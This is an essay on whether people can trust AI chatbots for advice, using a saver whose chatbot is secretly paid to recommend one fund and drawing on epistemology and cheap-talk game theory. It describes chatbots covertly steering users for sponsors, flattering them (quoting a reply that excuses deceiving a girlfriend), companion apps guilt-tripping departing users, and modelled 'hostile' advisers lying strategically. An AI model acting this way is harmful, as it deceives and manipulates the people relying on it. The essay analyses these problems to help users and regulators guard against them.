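A similar dispute concerns authority. Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as a person who knows more than we do about some subject and can tell us about it, which excludes anything without beliefs. According to Bell, Rico Hauswald revises the definition so that AI systems can count as authorities alongside people. Hauswald argues that people already defer to some sources that have no beliefs or do not testify. On this functional account, a source is an authority because it is better placed to get at the truth.

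If Hauswald is right, the case for deferring to machines holds even if they believe nothing. Sponsored answers are still a problem, because the chatbot's superior position helps the saver only if its answers reflect that position.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, however accurate their predictions. But they argue that a person who uses such a system properly can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. They conclude that questions about trust should concern the hybrid. A radiologist who knows when her scanning software tends to fail might form such a hybrid with it.

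The proposal works best when the human partner can tell that something has gone wrong. The saver consulted the chatbot because she cannot judge the funds herself, so if she forms a hybrid with it, neither half can detect the effect of the commission.

In 2026 philosophers argued over whether AI systems resemble human experts at all. Many have reasoned that since laypeople trust doctors whose thinking they cannot follow, they may trust opaque machines in the same way. Éloïse Boisseau rejects this analogy in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she disputes that human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objected to describing AI systems as making decisions or issuing diagnoses.

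In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer that the analogy was meant to show that AI systems could be sources of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that they are experts. They think Boisseau's objections to the analogy fail. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

People calibrate instruments against known results, but with experts they also ask about training, reputation and who is paying. A chatbot that gives financial advice needs both kinds of scrutiny, which lends some support to Majszak and Sartori. Boisseau is still right to resist the step from "opaque like a doctor" to "trustworthy like a doctor", because a chatbot doesn't risk losing a licence, as a doctor does, if it takes a secret commission.

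### What the dispute changes

If the sceptics are right, the saver can rely on her chatbot but not trust it, so she cannot accuse it of betraying her when she discovers the commission. The commission just explains why its advice was unreliable. Only the operator could have betrayed her, and whether it did depends on what it had promised or owed her. If the operator advertised impartial advice, it broke a commitment.

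Others can also be to blame. If a fund company planted fake reviews that influenced the chatbot, the fund company is at fault. If the chatbot praised Fund B only because she had said she liked it, perhaps nobody intended that. But as Peters points out, how a model works depends on choices made by the people and companies that build and run it, and the developer could have tested for flattery before releasing it. Calling the chatbot untrustworthy can distract people from asking who made these choices.

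Someone who only relies on a machine still needs to consider motives as well as its error rate, even when the machine is a simple instrument. Suppose one shop scale is always wrong by fifty grams, heavy or light at random, and another always reads fifty grams heavy. After a hundred purchases, the first scale's errors will mostly have cancelled out, and a customer will usually be within a kilogram of what she paid for. With the second scale, she will be five kilograms short. The scales are equally inaccurate on any single purchase, and nobody would say that either had betrayed her, but she has good reason to care that the shopkeeper is the one who adjusts the scale.

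Relying on a machine also means predicting that it will keep performing as it has. This is usually safe with an alarm clock, because nobody profits from making it ring late. But the operator of the saver's chatbot can change its instructions whenever a sponsor pays, so the saver has to know who controls it and what they stand to gain.

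## The case that trust requires matching interests

People had to work out which advisers to believe long before there were chatbots. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when she knows too little to settle the question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
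- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### What a chatbot user can find out

The chatbot will give the saver as many arguments as she asks for, and it will argue quickly and smoothly whatever it recommends. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes learn from an argument she can't assess. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. But he warns against treating quickness and smoothness as strong evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses also display them.

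The saver can also easily get agreement by asking another chatbot the same question. Goldman shows that a further opinion adds evidence only if the new adviser is more likely to agree when the original one is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the saver starts with no view, and each chatbot picks the better fund 80% of the time. After one chatbot recommends Fund B, she should be 80% confident in it. If an independent chatbot also recommends Fund B, she should be about 94% confident. But if the second chatbot runs on the same underlying model and always gives the same answer, she should stay at 80%. Goldman compares this to a guru's followers, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion. The saver usually doesn't know how independent her two chatbots are.

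Chatbots have no professional licences, so their closest thing to a credential is an exam or benchmark score, which measures skill rather than impartiality.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can check them because some claims that only experts can judge today become easy to judge later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. The saver has checked her chatbot's answers about tax in this way, but she can't check the choice between the funds for twenty years, and by then she will have paid the charges.

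Goldman considers a human expert's interests and biases among the easier things to find out. He cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could be innocent, since a company may prefer to sponsor work on drugs it already expects to do well. Still, knowing only who paid for an analysis would help a reader judge it.

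A saver using a chatbot can find out roughly how the company makes its money, because firms announce their advertising businesses, but not whether a commission influenced the particular answer she got.

Goldman's advice also works best when only one of two experts has a conflict of interest. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what we should do when all the experts may be biased, or when we don't know which of them are, and suggests that we are often in this situation. People choosing between commercial chatbots often face the same problem.

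### Competence and alignment

Goldman treats an expert's interests as one clue among several, while Manzini and colleagues make matching interests a condition of trust. They note that users may trust an AI assistant, its developer or both, and that in each case users expect competence and alignment with their own values and interests. An assistant deserves trust only if it meets both expectations, which in turn requires a developer that meets them too.

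| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It is aligned with the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It is able to build an assistant that can do this | It has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant |

The bottom right condition requires both skill and the right motive. A developer might mean well but not know how to stop its model from flattering people, or it might have the skill but prefer to sell the recommendations.

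Manzini and colleagues acknowledge in a note that they simplify by dividing everything between assistant and developer. The saver's chatbot has a separate operator, so she needs the bottom row to hold for every firm that can change its answer.

All six authors worked at Google, five of them at Google DeepMind, so Goldman would want a reader to notice that their employer develops AI assistants. They write that a developer has a reason to align its product with users, because alignment encourages people to adopt it and stay loyal, but that profit and other goals may compete with that incentive. They also cite the observation that companies improve their reputations as soon as they sign up to commitments and often suffer little if they break them. These concessions don't help Google, which makes them more believable, but the conclusion that developers can earn trust by supplying the right evidence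 is one that Google could accept.

They want that evidence gathered at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers should test whether the assistant is safe and aligned, and study how people respond to it. A friendly manner, for example, may create trust that the assistant has not earned.
- **Organisational practices.** A developer can publish its principles, set up internal review bodies and have separate teams test its models. It can also make claims precise enough for others to prove false.
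- **Third-party governance.** Regulators, auditors and professional bodies can check that the developer's own monitoring is sound, hold it to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Manzini and colleagues think all three are necessary. Testers can't foresee everything that will happen once millions of people use an assistant, and commercial objectives put pressure on a company's internal procedures. Even with all three in place, the evidence suggests but does not prove that an assistant is trustworthy.

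In the saver's case, the levels differ a lot in value. Good design by the developer doesn't stop the operator from adding an instruction later. A published promise of impartial advice is more useful, but mainly if somebody checks it. An auditor with access to the operator's instructions would find the line about Fund B in minutes.

The paper also warns against too little trust. People who refuse to use even a well-aligned assistant miss out on tutoring, advice and help at work, and groups that earlier technologies have harmed may lose the most.

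### Services that seem like friends

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept those drawbacks for now. In *Can You Trust AI?* (2023), they write that "you have no reason to trust today's leading generative AI tools." They expected developers to largely fix the problem of made-up facts, but they object that users don't know how a company trained its system or what it has told the system to do. Researchers had uncovered the secret rules behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, and found them largely harmless, but the rules could change at any time.

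Schneier and Sanders's main example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When asked whether Amazon was a monopoly, it said it didn't know, though it would readily criticise other technology companies. This comparison is a crude version of the test in which the commissions are swapped, since only the company in the question changes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which an instruction to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, restricted its mentions of Musk and President Trump.

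Schneier and Sanders advise people to treat a chatbot's travel tips or political information as they would a billboard or a campaign volunteer, at least until governments provide strong consumer protection. This goes too far as a guide to what to believe. Most chatbot answers, unlike billboards, have no sponsor, and it would be dangerous to give a warning about mixing two medicines no more weight than an advertisement. Their claim is more convincing if it concerns trust in the narrower sense, because a user who knows nothing about the chatbot's instructions has no grounds for thinking that the firm behind the answer is on her side, even if the answer is probably right.

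Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, argues that people trust these systems because they confuse two kinds of trust. We trust friends because of their morals and their reputation with us, and strangers because laws and security technology make their behaviour predictable. You can ask a friend to take a package across town, or you can pay the post office to do it without knowing anything about the postal workers' character. Schneier thinks we mistake companies for friends when they are services, and that companies profit from the mistake.

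Schneier calls this a category error, but unlike some philosophers, he does not think that trusting any machine is one. He thinks an AI system could be a perfectly trustworthy service. He worries about "double agents", services that appear to work for the user while secretly working for their owners. He expects AI to make the confusion worse because people will talk to it in ordinary language, it will know them intimately, and they will often have no real alternative to it.

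*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) develops a similar idea. The dilemma arises when people trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Erickson groups the resulting harms into covert advertising (such as the saver's commission), political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance, and considers structural and technical remedies.

Another paper from the same winter, *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026), instead compares the chatbot to a trained salesperson, who makes customers feel understood and lowers their resistance. The comparison is a good one, except that car buyers know a salesperson is there to sell, so they expect some enthusiasm about the cars and allow for it. The saver has no such warning about her chatbot, which in that respect is more like a friend who has taken a job with the dealer without telling her.

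But these accounts explain only some misplaced trust. The saver's chatbot can mislead her even if she feels no friendship for it. She might think of it as a service, like a calculator or a library catalogue, and therefore assume that nobody has paid for it to favour one fund.

### Human advisers have interests too

One objection is that if trust is justified only when an adviser has no competing interest, people are almost never justified in trusting anyone, including their doctors. A surgeon may earn more by operating and a broker by selling, yet people have long trusted both.

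The objection defeats the strict version of the view, but it doesn't show that people should trust chatbots as they trust doctors, because people don't trust all human advisers equally. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, observes that some people trust their doctors but few now trust bankers. Both have money at stake, so financial interest alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that patients think something keeps the doctor's financial interest in check, such as professional duties, the opinion of colleagues or the doctor's conscience.

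A more reasonable requirement is therefore that the adviser have a reason to serve the client that outweighs any reasons not to. People can easily assume that a chatbot meets this requirement when it doesn't. Manzini and colleagues note that someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may come to expect the same commitment to her health that patients expect from doctors because of doctors' professional duties. The assistant may sound like a doctor without anyone having taken on those duties.

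Replacing a broker with a chatbot also removes the employee's interests, good and bad, and leaves the firm's. If a brokerage tells its staff to push Fund B, a broker with a conscience can refuse, resign or drop a hint to a favourite customer, whereas the saver's chatbot follows the instruction in every conversation. But a chatbot has no mortgage or sales bonus, so an honest firm that uses one doesn't have to worry about staff who put their own income first.

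### Whether repeat business keeps firms honest

Russell Hardin argues that a trustworthy adviser takes the client's interests into account to keep the relationship going. He calls this "encapsulated interest" in a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes. If he is right, a firm's interests might be enough for trust, because the firm needs only to want its customers back, even if it has no conscience or goodwill.

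Hardin's theory also explains why a lucky match of interests isn't enough. He discusses the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could rely on him to walk past their windows at the same time each day. In Hardin's view, they could not trust him to do it unless he had their interests at heart when he decided to walk. Likewise, Fund B may turn out to be better for the saver, but the operator would have recommended it even if it were worse. She needs an operator with a reason to recommend whichever fund is better for her.

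The hope of keeping her as a customer provides that reason only if she is likely enough to discover the commission. Suppose the operator will earn $600 in commission over the years if she buys Fund B. She pays $8 a month for the chatbot and would stay for ten years, paying $960 in total, but will cancel at once if she discovers the commission. Ignoring costs and the timing of payments, honest advice is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 62.5%. If the chance is 5%, cheating earns the operator $600 in commission and loses it an average of $48 in subscription fees.

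A defender of Hardin can reasonably answer that the operator has many customers and that only one of them, or one journalist, has to expose it. If a million savers each have a one in ten thousand chance of discovering the commission, somebody almost certainly will. A large firm should therefore fear exposure more than a small one. But exposure deters a firm only if it drives customers away. On the same figures, and assuming it keeps the commissions, the operator still comes out ahead unless more than 62.5% of its customers leave. A firm that is short of cash or about to be sold may not care much about keeping its customers anyway.

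A firm's wish to keep its customers protects them mainly from faults they can notice. If a chatbot recommends a laptop that doesn't exist, customers soon find out, and a firm that wants them back has good reason to fix the problem. They are much less likely to notice if it recommends a plausible but slightly worse fund. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company betraying its customers' trust. Volkswagen had a valuable reputation to lose, but drivers had no way of measuring their cars' emissions.

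Repeat business may even leave the saver worse off. To keep her as a customer, the operator has a reason to make the chatbot accurate about her tax return, where she would discover a mistake. Those accurate answers lead her to believe what it says about the fund.

A further difficulty for Hardin's account is that a firm can keep customers by pleasing them. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study in which people rated flattering answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot for advice. They could not tell which answers were flattering and found both kinds equally neutral. When one user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Even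 one flattering conversation left participants less willing to take responsibility for their behaviour.

The study concluded that companies have had little incentive to reduce flattery, because users like it and it keeps them engaged. Schneier calls the flattery a design decision by the companies. According to *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), such tendencies can also emerge as by-products of training. Schneier may be too quick to assume intent, but the incentive is the same either way, since a firm that profits from a fault has less reason to look for it. Charging users instead of sponsors wouldn't solve this, because people who enjoy the flattery will renew their subscriptions.

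Companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, show that valuing a relationship doesn't always mean serving the other person. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving, and others suggested that the user couldn't leave. An app that answers like this certainly favours continuing the relationship. Hardin's definition also requires it to take the user's interests into account, which he expected to follow from valuing the relationship.

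The need for repeat business still gives companies some incentive to make chatbots accurate. That incentive probably explains much of the improvement in their answers to everyday questions, and a saver who asks how compound interest works can reasonably rely on it. It is weakest for advice that is expensive, rarely repeated and hard to check, which is also the advice a sponsor would pay most to influence.

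Hardin (2004) wrote that in a large society, dealings with people we don't know well are likely to need some regulation. Schneier agrees that the market will not produce this kind of trust by itself. One proposal is to give AI firms a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in the user's interest. The operator would then have a reason to recommend the better fund even if the saver would never notice the difference, though someone would still have to be able to catch violations.

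## The case for using advice that may be biased, at a discount

The saver can also discount the chatbot's advice, giving it some weight without fully believing it. Economists have studied this approach since the early 1980s, mostly with human advisers in mind, and have used models to work out exactly how much such advice is worth to a sensible user. Real people may well use the advice differently.

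### An adviser with a known bias

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows something that the user doesn't and sends her a message. The message takes no effort or money to send, and she can't check it. She then makes a decision, which the model represents as a number. In the simplest version, the adviser always wants that number to be higher than is best for her by a fixed amount, and she knows the amount.

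Suppose the saver asks what share of her money to put in Fund B. She thinks every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be the best for her. Her loss grows with the square of her mistake, so missing by 20 points is four times as bad as missing by 10. The chatbot knows the best share, but its instructions are to steer her toward a share 10 points higher, a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

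If she took exact figures at face value, the chatbot would report 60% whenever the right answer was 50%. If she subtracted 10 points to correct for this, it would do better by adding 20, and if she subtracted 20, it would do better by adding 30. So she can't rely on any exact figure.

She can rely on a vaguer message. Suppose the chatbot says only whether the right share is below or above 30%. If she believes it, her best choice is the middle of the range, which is 15% or 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, the chatbot's target is 40%, which is 25 points from both choices, so neither message serves it better. When the right share is 20%, its target is 30%, which is closer to 15%. When the right share is 40%, its target is 50%, which is closer to 65%. In both cases the true message brings her choice closer to the chatbot's target. Since the chatbot never gains by lying, she can believe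 what it says.

The dividing line has to be at 30%. If it were at 50%, she would choose 25% or 75%. A chatbot that knew the right share was 45% would want 55%, which is closer to 75%, so it would lie.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for this case, which is that each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, two ranges have widths *w* and *w* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.3. Three ranges would have widths *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to at least 1.2, so she can believe at most two messages. At a bias of 0.25, the lower of two ranges has zero width, and at that bias or above she can't believe any message. Smaller biases allow more detail, with four ranges at a bias of 0.04 and seven at 0.01.

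Even two vague messages help the saver considerably. Without advice, she would choose 50% and typically miss by about 29 points (root-mean-square). With the two messages, she would typically miss by about 18 points, and her average loss would be 63% lower.

The model also allows a worse outcome, in which she ignores the chatbot, so it has no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides expect to do best when the chatbot's messages are as detailed as she can believe.

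Language models proved easier to correct for than this theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the true value, a bias and the rule for scoring their payoff, and asked each to send a message to the user. One model often broke the required format, but the others typically reported the true value plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. But the researchers scored the messages with a statistical procedure fitted to each model's habits, so vagueness would only have lowered the models' payoffs. The experiment therefore doesn't show what they would do if vagueness raised their payoffs.

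An adviser that learns from rewards may also reveal more than the theory allows. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the rational adviser with a simple algorithm that learns to favour whichever messages have led to higher rewards. They prove that Crawford and Sobel's ranges are then unstable. In their simulations, the algorithm lumps high values together but describes lower ones almost exactly, in a language that keeps changing as it tries to exaggerate. The user is better off than in the best case of the original model. However, Calvano and colleagues assume that the user always knows the algorithm's current language, which someone who asks about a savings fund once in twenty years has no chance to learn.

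### An adviser that may be honest or hostile

The saver doesn't know whether her chatbot is biased, or by how much. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a user in roughly this position. The adviser truthfully reports what it believes with a known probability, called the alignment probability. Otherwise it may say anything. The user picks a rule for responding to advice, judging each rule by how well she would do on average if a misaligned adviser did her as much harm as it could.

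Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule for using possibly biased advice always has the same form. The decision-maker takes any report within a set called the "trust region" at face value, and replaces any report outside it with the "closest safe interpretation" inside it. In practice, she follows moderate advice and cuts back extreme advice.

The simplest case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Fund B's manager will beat the index by enough to cover the higher charge." Suppose the saver starts at 50%, and an honest adviser is equally likely to report any probability from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that she wants her own estimate to be as accurate as possible, again with a squared loss. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give these trust regions:

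| Alignment probability | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even if she is 90% sure that the adviser is honest, she should treat a report of 99% as if it were 76%. Suppose she asks 1,000 such questions. The adviser is honest on 900 of them. It reports a probability above 76% on about 215 of those 900, and the statement is true in about 189 of those cases. On the other 100 questions, the adviser wants to mislead her. In about 50 of these it thinks the statement is probably false, so it reports a very high probability, and the statement is true anyway about 12 times. Altogether she hears a probability above 76% about 265 times, and the statement is true in about 201 of those cases, or 76%.

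In the model's equilibrium, a hostile adviser spreads its false reports so that every figure above 76% deserves the same belief. If she believed a report of 99% more than one of 80%, the adviser would say 99% more often.

The trust region need not be symmetrical. It tends to extend toward beliefs where new information would change the user's decision least, because a false report does less damage there.

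The user's own evidence still counts under this rule. She combines it with the adviser's report in the usual way, after cutting the report back if necessary. That puts Dworczak and Smolin closer to Lange's total evidence view than to preemption, though they limit how much weight the machine's answer can carry. They add that the user should never share her private information with the adviser. This follows from their model because the adviser's knowledge is fixed in advance, so telling it more can't improve an honest answer. But it would be poor advice for most people who use chatbots. For example, a saver who hides her plan to buy a house in three years will get worse advice from an honest chatbot.

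Dworczak and Smolin suggest using their rule in radiology. If a model estimated the probability that a tumour was malignant, doctors would use middling estimates unchanged and replace very high or very low ones with the nearest trusted value. A near-certain result would count as strong evidence, but doctors would want another test before treating it as settled. If the machine is unbiased, the rule wastes time on extra tests when a near-certain result was already correct. The rule makes more sense where someone might gain from a false result than for a scanner that a hospital owns and has tested itself.

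### Why one half matters, and when less will do

Dworczak and Smolin also find that advice is always worth having when the probability of alignment is above one half, provided that any change in the user's beliefs would help her make a better decision.

For true-or-false questions, an alignment probability above 50% is also necessary to guarantee that the advice is useful. Suppose the adviser knows the answer and the user thinks "true" and "false" are equally likely. If the alignment probability is 60%, the adviser gives the right answer at least 60% of the time, even if it lies whenever it is misaligned, so its answer is useful. If the probability is 50% and the adviser always lies when misaligned, it is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

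If an adviser has a 40% chance of being aligned and always lies when misaligned, it will be right only 40% of the time, and the user can do better than chance by believing the opposite of what it says. A cleverer hostile adviser prevents this by telling the truth one time in six when misaligned. It is then right exactly 50% of the time (the honest 40% plus a sixth of the other 60%), so its answers are useless.

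The more possible answers there are, the lower an adviser's alignment probability can be while its advice is still worth following. Suppose the saver has no idea which of ten funds is best, but the adviser knows. If the alignment probability is only 20%, the adviser still names the best fund at least 20% of the time, while guessing would find it 10% of the time. In general, when the adviser can tell all the possible answers apart, following it beats guessing if its alignment probability exceeds one divided by the number of answers.

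The threshold isn't always this low. It goes back up to one half if the adviser can tell only whether the best fund is among the first five or the last five. The example also treats every wrong fund as equally bad. If one of the ten were a scam, a hostile adviser that recognised it could recommend it 80% of the time. The saver would be safer choosing at random, since she would then pick the scam only 10% of the time. She might still learn something from the adviser's answer, but she shouldn't just follow it.

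### A choice between two funds

The saver actually has to choose between two funds, and for that choice the threshold is usually higher than one half. A small change in her beliefs may be useless to her, because she may still buy the same fund.

Suppose that, given everything the adviser knows, Fund B has an even chance of leaving her $600 better off or $400 worse off than Fund A. Weighted by probability, the possible gain from choosing B, *G*, is $300, and the possible loss, *L*, is $200. In hundreds of dollars, *G* = 3 and *L* = 2.

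If she ignores the adviser, she can always buy Fund A, which counts as 0, or always buy Fund B, which is worth *G* − *L* = 1. So without advice she buys Fund B.

If she follows an honest adviser, she buys B exactly when it is better and gets *G* = 3. If she follows a hostile one, she buys B exactly when it is worse and gets −*L* = −2. With an alignment probability of *p*, following the adviser is worth

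3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2.

This must be more than the 1 she would get by always buying Fund B, so 5*p* must be more than 3, and *p* must be more than 0.6. At 0.55, following the adviser is still worth 0.75, or $75, but she would do better to ignore it and get $100 from Fund B.

The same steps give the general rule. If *G* is larger than *L*, following pays when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *G* − *L*.

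Adding *L* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *G*, so *p* must be above *G*/(*L* + *G*). If *L* is larger than *G*, she would buy Fund A without advice and get 0. Following the advice is then better when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must be above *L*/(*L* + *G*). In both cases the threshold is max(*L*, *G*)/(*L* + *G*), which is Dworczak and Smolin's result.

The threshold is one half when *G* and *L* are equal, and it rises as they move apart. If *G* were 9 and *L* were 1, the saver would need to be more than 90% sure that the adviser is honest. Her default is already good, so an honest adviser can add little, while a hostile one can harm her a lot by talking her out of it.

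A user with only two options and no private information can't really apply a discount. Dworczak and Smolin show that she should either follow the adviser completely or ignore it, except exactly at the threshold between the two. A compromise, such as following it half the time, never does better than the better of these, because her expected payoff changes linearly with how often she follows the advice.

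### Choosing what the machine gets to see

A user can also limit the damage before she hears any advice, by choosing what to reveal. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask which facts about patients a user should share with an AI system that may be misaligned. As in Dworczak and Smolin's model, the system either shares the user's goals or harms her as much as it can. But Fudenberg and Liang's user can check part of what the system reports against her records.

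In the paper's main example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. A hospital with 100 patients gains one point for each patient it treats successfully and loses one for each it treats unsuccessfully. Without more information, it treats nobody, because treating everyone would score −20. The hospital then gives the system a new fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40 and 60, and asks how the groups differ.

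In both the best and worst cases, the treatment works for all 40 patients in the smaller group and none of the 60 in the larger one. In the best case, the system reports this, and the hospital treats the smaller group and scores 40. In the worst case, the system reports that the treatment works for nobody in the smaller group and two thirds of the larger one. That would also be 40 patients, so the report fits the hospital's records perfectly. The hospital treats all 60 patients in the larger group and scores −60.

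A more cautious hospital could reveal a fact that singles out just under 20 patients. A hostile system can then get those patients treated wrongly, but not the rest. There are more than 80 others, and to make the hospital treat them, the system would have to claim that the treatment works for at least half of them. That is more than 40 patients, which the records rule out. The best and worst scores are now about 20 and −20.

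If *p* is the chance that the system is aligned, the cautious choice is worth 40*p* − 20 and the bolder one 100*p* − 60. The hospital should therefore reveal nothing when *p* is below one half, single out the small group when it is between one half and two thirds, and reveal the more informative fact above that. When the treatment works for fewer than a third of patients or more than two thirds, the hospital should skip the middle stage and switch from revealing nothing to revealing as much as is useful when *p* reaches one half.

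These figures assume extremes of both luck and loyalty. The hospital doesn't know in advance whether the new fact is relevant to the treatment. If the fact is irrelevant, even a perfectly loyal system can't score 40.

The saver has no records that would expose a false claim about Fund B, but she too can limit how much the chatbot influences. If she lets it decide where $2,000 goes and puts the other $8,000 in Fund A, a bad recommendation costs her a fifth as much. A good one also gains her a fifth as much, so this is worthwhile mainly if she cares more about avoiding a large loss than about her average result.

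### A seller wants a sale

A hostile adviser in these models wants to hurt the user. The operator of the saver's chatbot wants her to buy Fund B, but it has no wish to hurt her and would be happy for the fund to do well.

Suppose *G* = 3 and *L* = 2 as before, but a misaligned chatbot always recommends Fund B. She would buy Fund B without advice, so following a misaligned chatbot costs her nothing. An aligned one sometimes steers her to Fund A and saves her a loss. Following the chatbot is therefore worthwhile at any probability of alignment above zero, whereas the worst-case rule required more than 0.6.

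If the numbers are reversed, so that *G* = 2 and *L* = 3, she would buy Fund A without advice. Following an honest chatbot is worth 2, and following one that always recommends B is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The average value, 2*p* − (1 − *p*), is positive when *p* is above one third. The worst-case threshold is again 0.6.

She can also calculate how far to discount the recommendation. Imagine 100 savers, 60 with a chatbot that is honest and always right, and 40 with one that always recommends Fund B. In each group, Fund A is better for half the savers and Fund B for the other half. The honest chatbot recommends Fund B to 30 savers and is right for all of them. The other recommends it to all 40 of its users and is right for 20. Fund B is therefore the better choice for 50 of the 70 savers who hear it recommended, so each of them should be about 71% confident in the recommendation. A saver who hears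 "Fund A" can be certain, because only the honest chatbot recommends it.

Dworczak and Smolin's guarantee still covers this kind of seller, because it holds even in the worst case. But their rule is poorly suited to one. A seller that wants to seem reasonable can make a moderate case for Fund B, and a user who discounts only extreme reports will accept it in full. If she knows which fund pays the commission, she should discount even mild praise of that fund.

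Some advice is credible even when the user knows that the adviser cares only about the sale. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, and their example works equally well with funds. Suppose one of two funds is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A saver will buy a fund only if she is at least 75% sure it is the good one. The adviser earns 1 if she buys Fund A, 2 if she buys Fund B and nothing if she buys neither.

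In the outcome Lipnowski and Ravid describe, the adviser recommends B whenever B is good and a third of the time when A is good. A recommendation of B is then right exactly 75% of the time, which leaves her indifferent between buying and not buying, and she buys half the time. A recommendation of A is always right, so she always follows it. Either recommendation earns the adviser an average of 1, so it has no reason to recommend B more often. Its recommendations of B keep some credibility because it sometimes recommends A and gives up the larger commission.

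This works only because the adviser earns something from both funds, whereas the operator of the saver's chatbot earns nothing from Fund A. If praising Fund B could lead to a sale, an adviser that cared only about its income would praise it every time, and she would learn nothing from the praise. With such a commission, a recommendation of Fund B is useful only if the commission might not have decided it.

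Uncertainty about bias can also distort the advice of unbiased advisers. Chung and Harbaugh tested a similar game in the laboratory in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. An adviser recommended one of two options, and a second player chose either option or neither. When the adviser was known to earn more from one option, its recommendations of that option were still informative, though less so. When the second player wasn't sure whether the adviser earned more from one option, biased advisers lied more. Advisers who earned the same from both options tended to recommend the one that didn't look suspicious, even when it was worse, because the second player was more likely to accept it.

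So the saver can't always take a recommendation of Fund A as proof of honesty. An operator that earned the same from both funds, and knew customers were suspicious of Fund B, might push Fund A to make a sale. That risk is smaller with a chatbot that earns nothing no matter what she buys.

Despite these results, the theory is divided on whether users are always better off knowing an adviser's bias. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many situations both sides do better if the bias stays hidden, because a strongly biased adviser can then communicate more precisely. Chung and Harbaugh's experiment suggests the opposite, at least for a choice between separate products, which is closer to the saver's problem.

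### Where the probability comes from

To use any of these rules, a person has to estimate how likely the adviser is to be honest, and users of commercial chatbots have little evidence for such an estimate. The saver could know the formula for the threshold and still not know whether her chatbot's probability of being honest is above it.

This is less damaging than it looks when she is choosing between two options. The value of following the adviser, 5*p* − 2, is linear in *p*, so only her average estimate of *p* matters. If she thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, she can use 0.65. A small mistake near the threshold also loses her little. If she uses 0.61 when the truth is 0.59, she follows the adviser, which is worth $95, instead of ignoring it, which is worth $100. A large mistake can lose her much more. If she uses 0.8 when the truth is 0.4, following the adviser is worth nothing,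 and she gives up the whole $100.

A user who applies the same discount to advice on every subject is likely to make large mistakes, because a chatbot can be much less honest and accurate on questions that a sponsor has paid to influence.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision to an AI system is rational only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with the user's. Delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational with only moderate alignment if the system is accurate enough or can do enough that the user can't, but the user still has to know which kinds to delegate.

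The alignment probability is also fixed in these models, but it may depend on what users do. A fund company gains little by paying for recommendations that nobody follows. If most savers decided their chatbots were honest enough to follow, recommendations would become more valuable to sponsors, and operators would have more reason to sell them.

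## Whether looking impartial is evidence of being impartial

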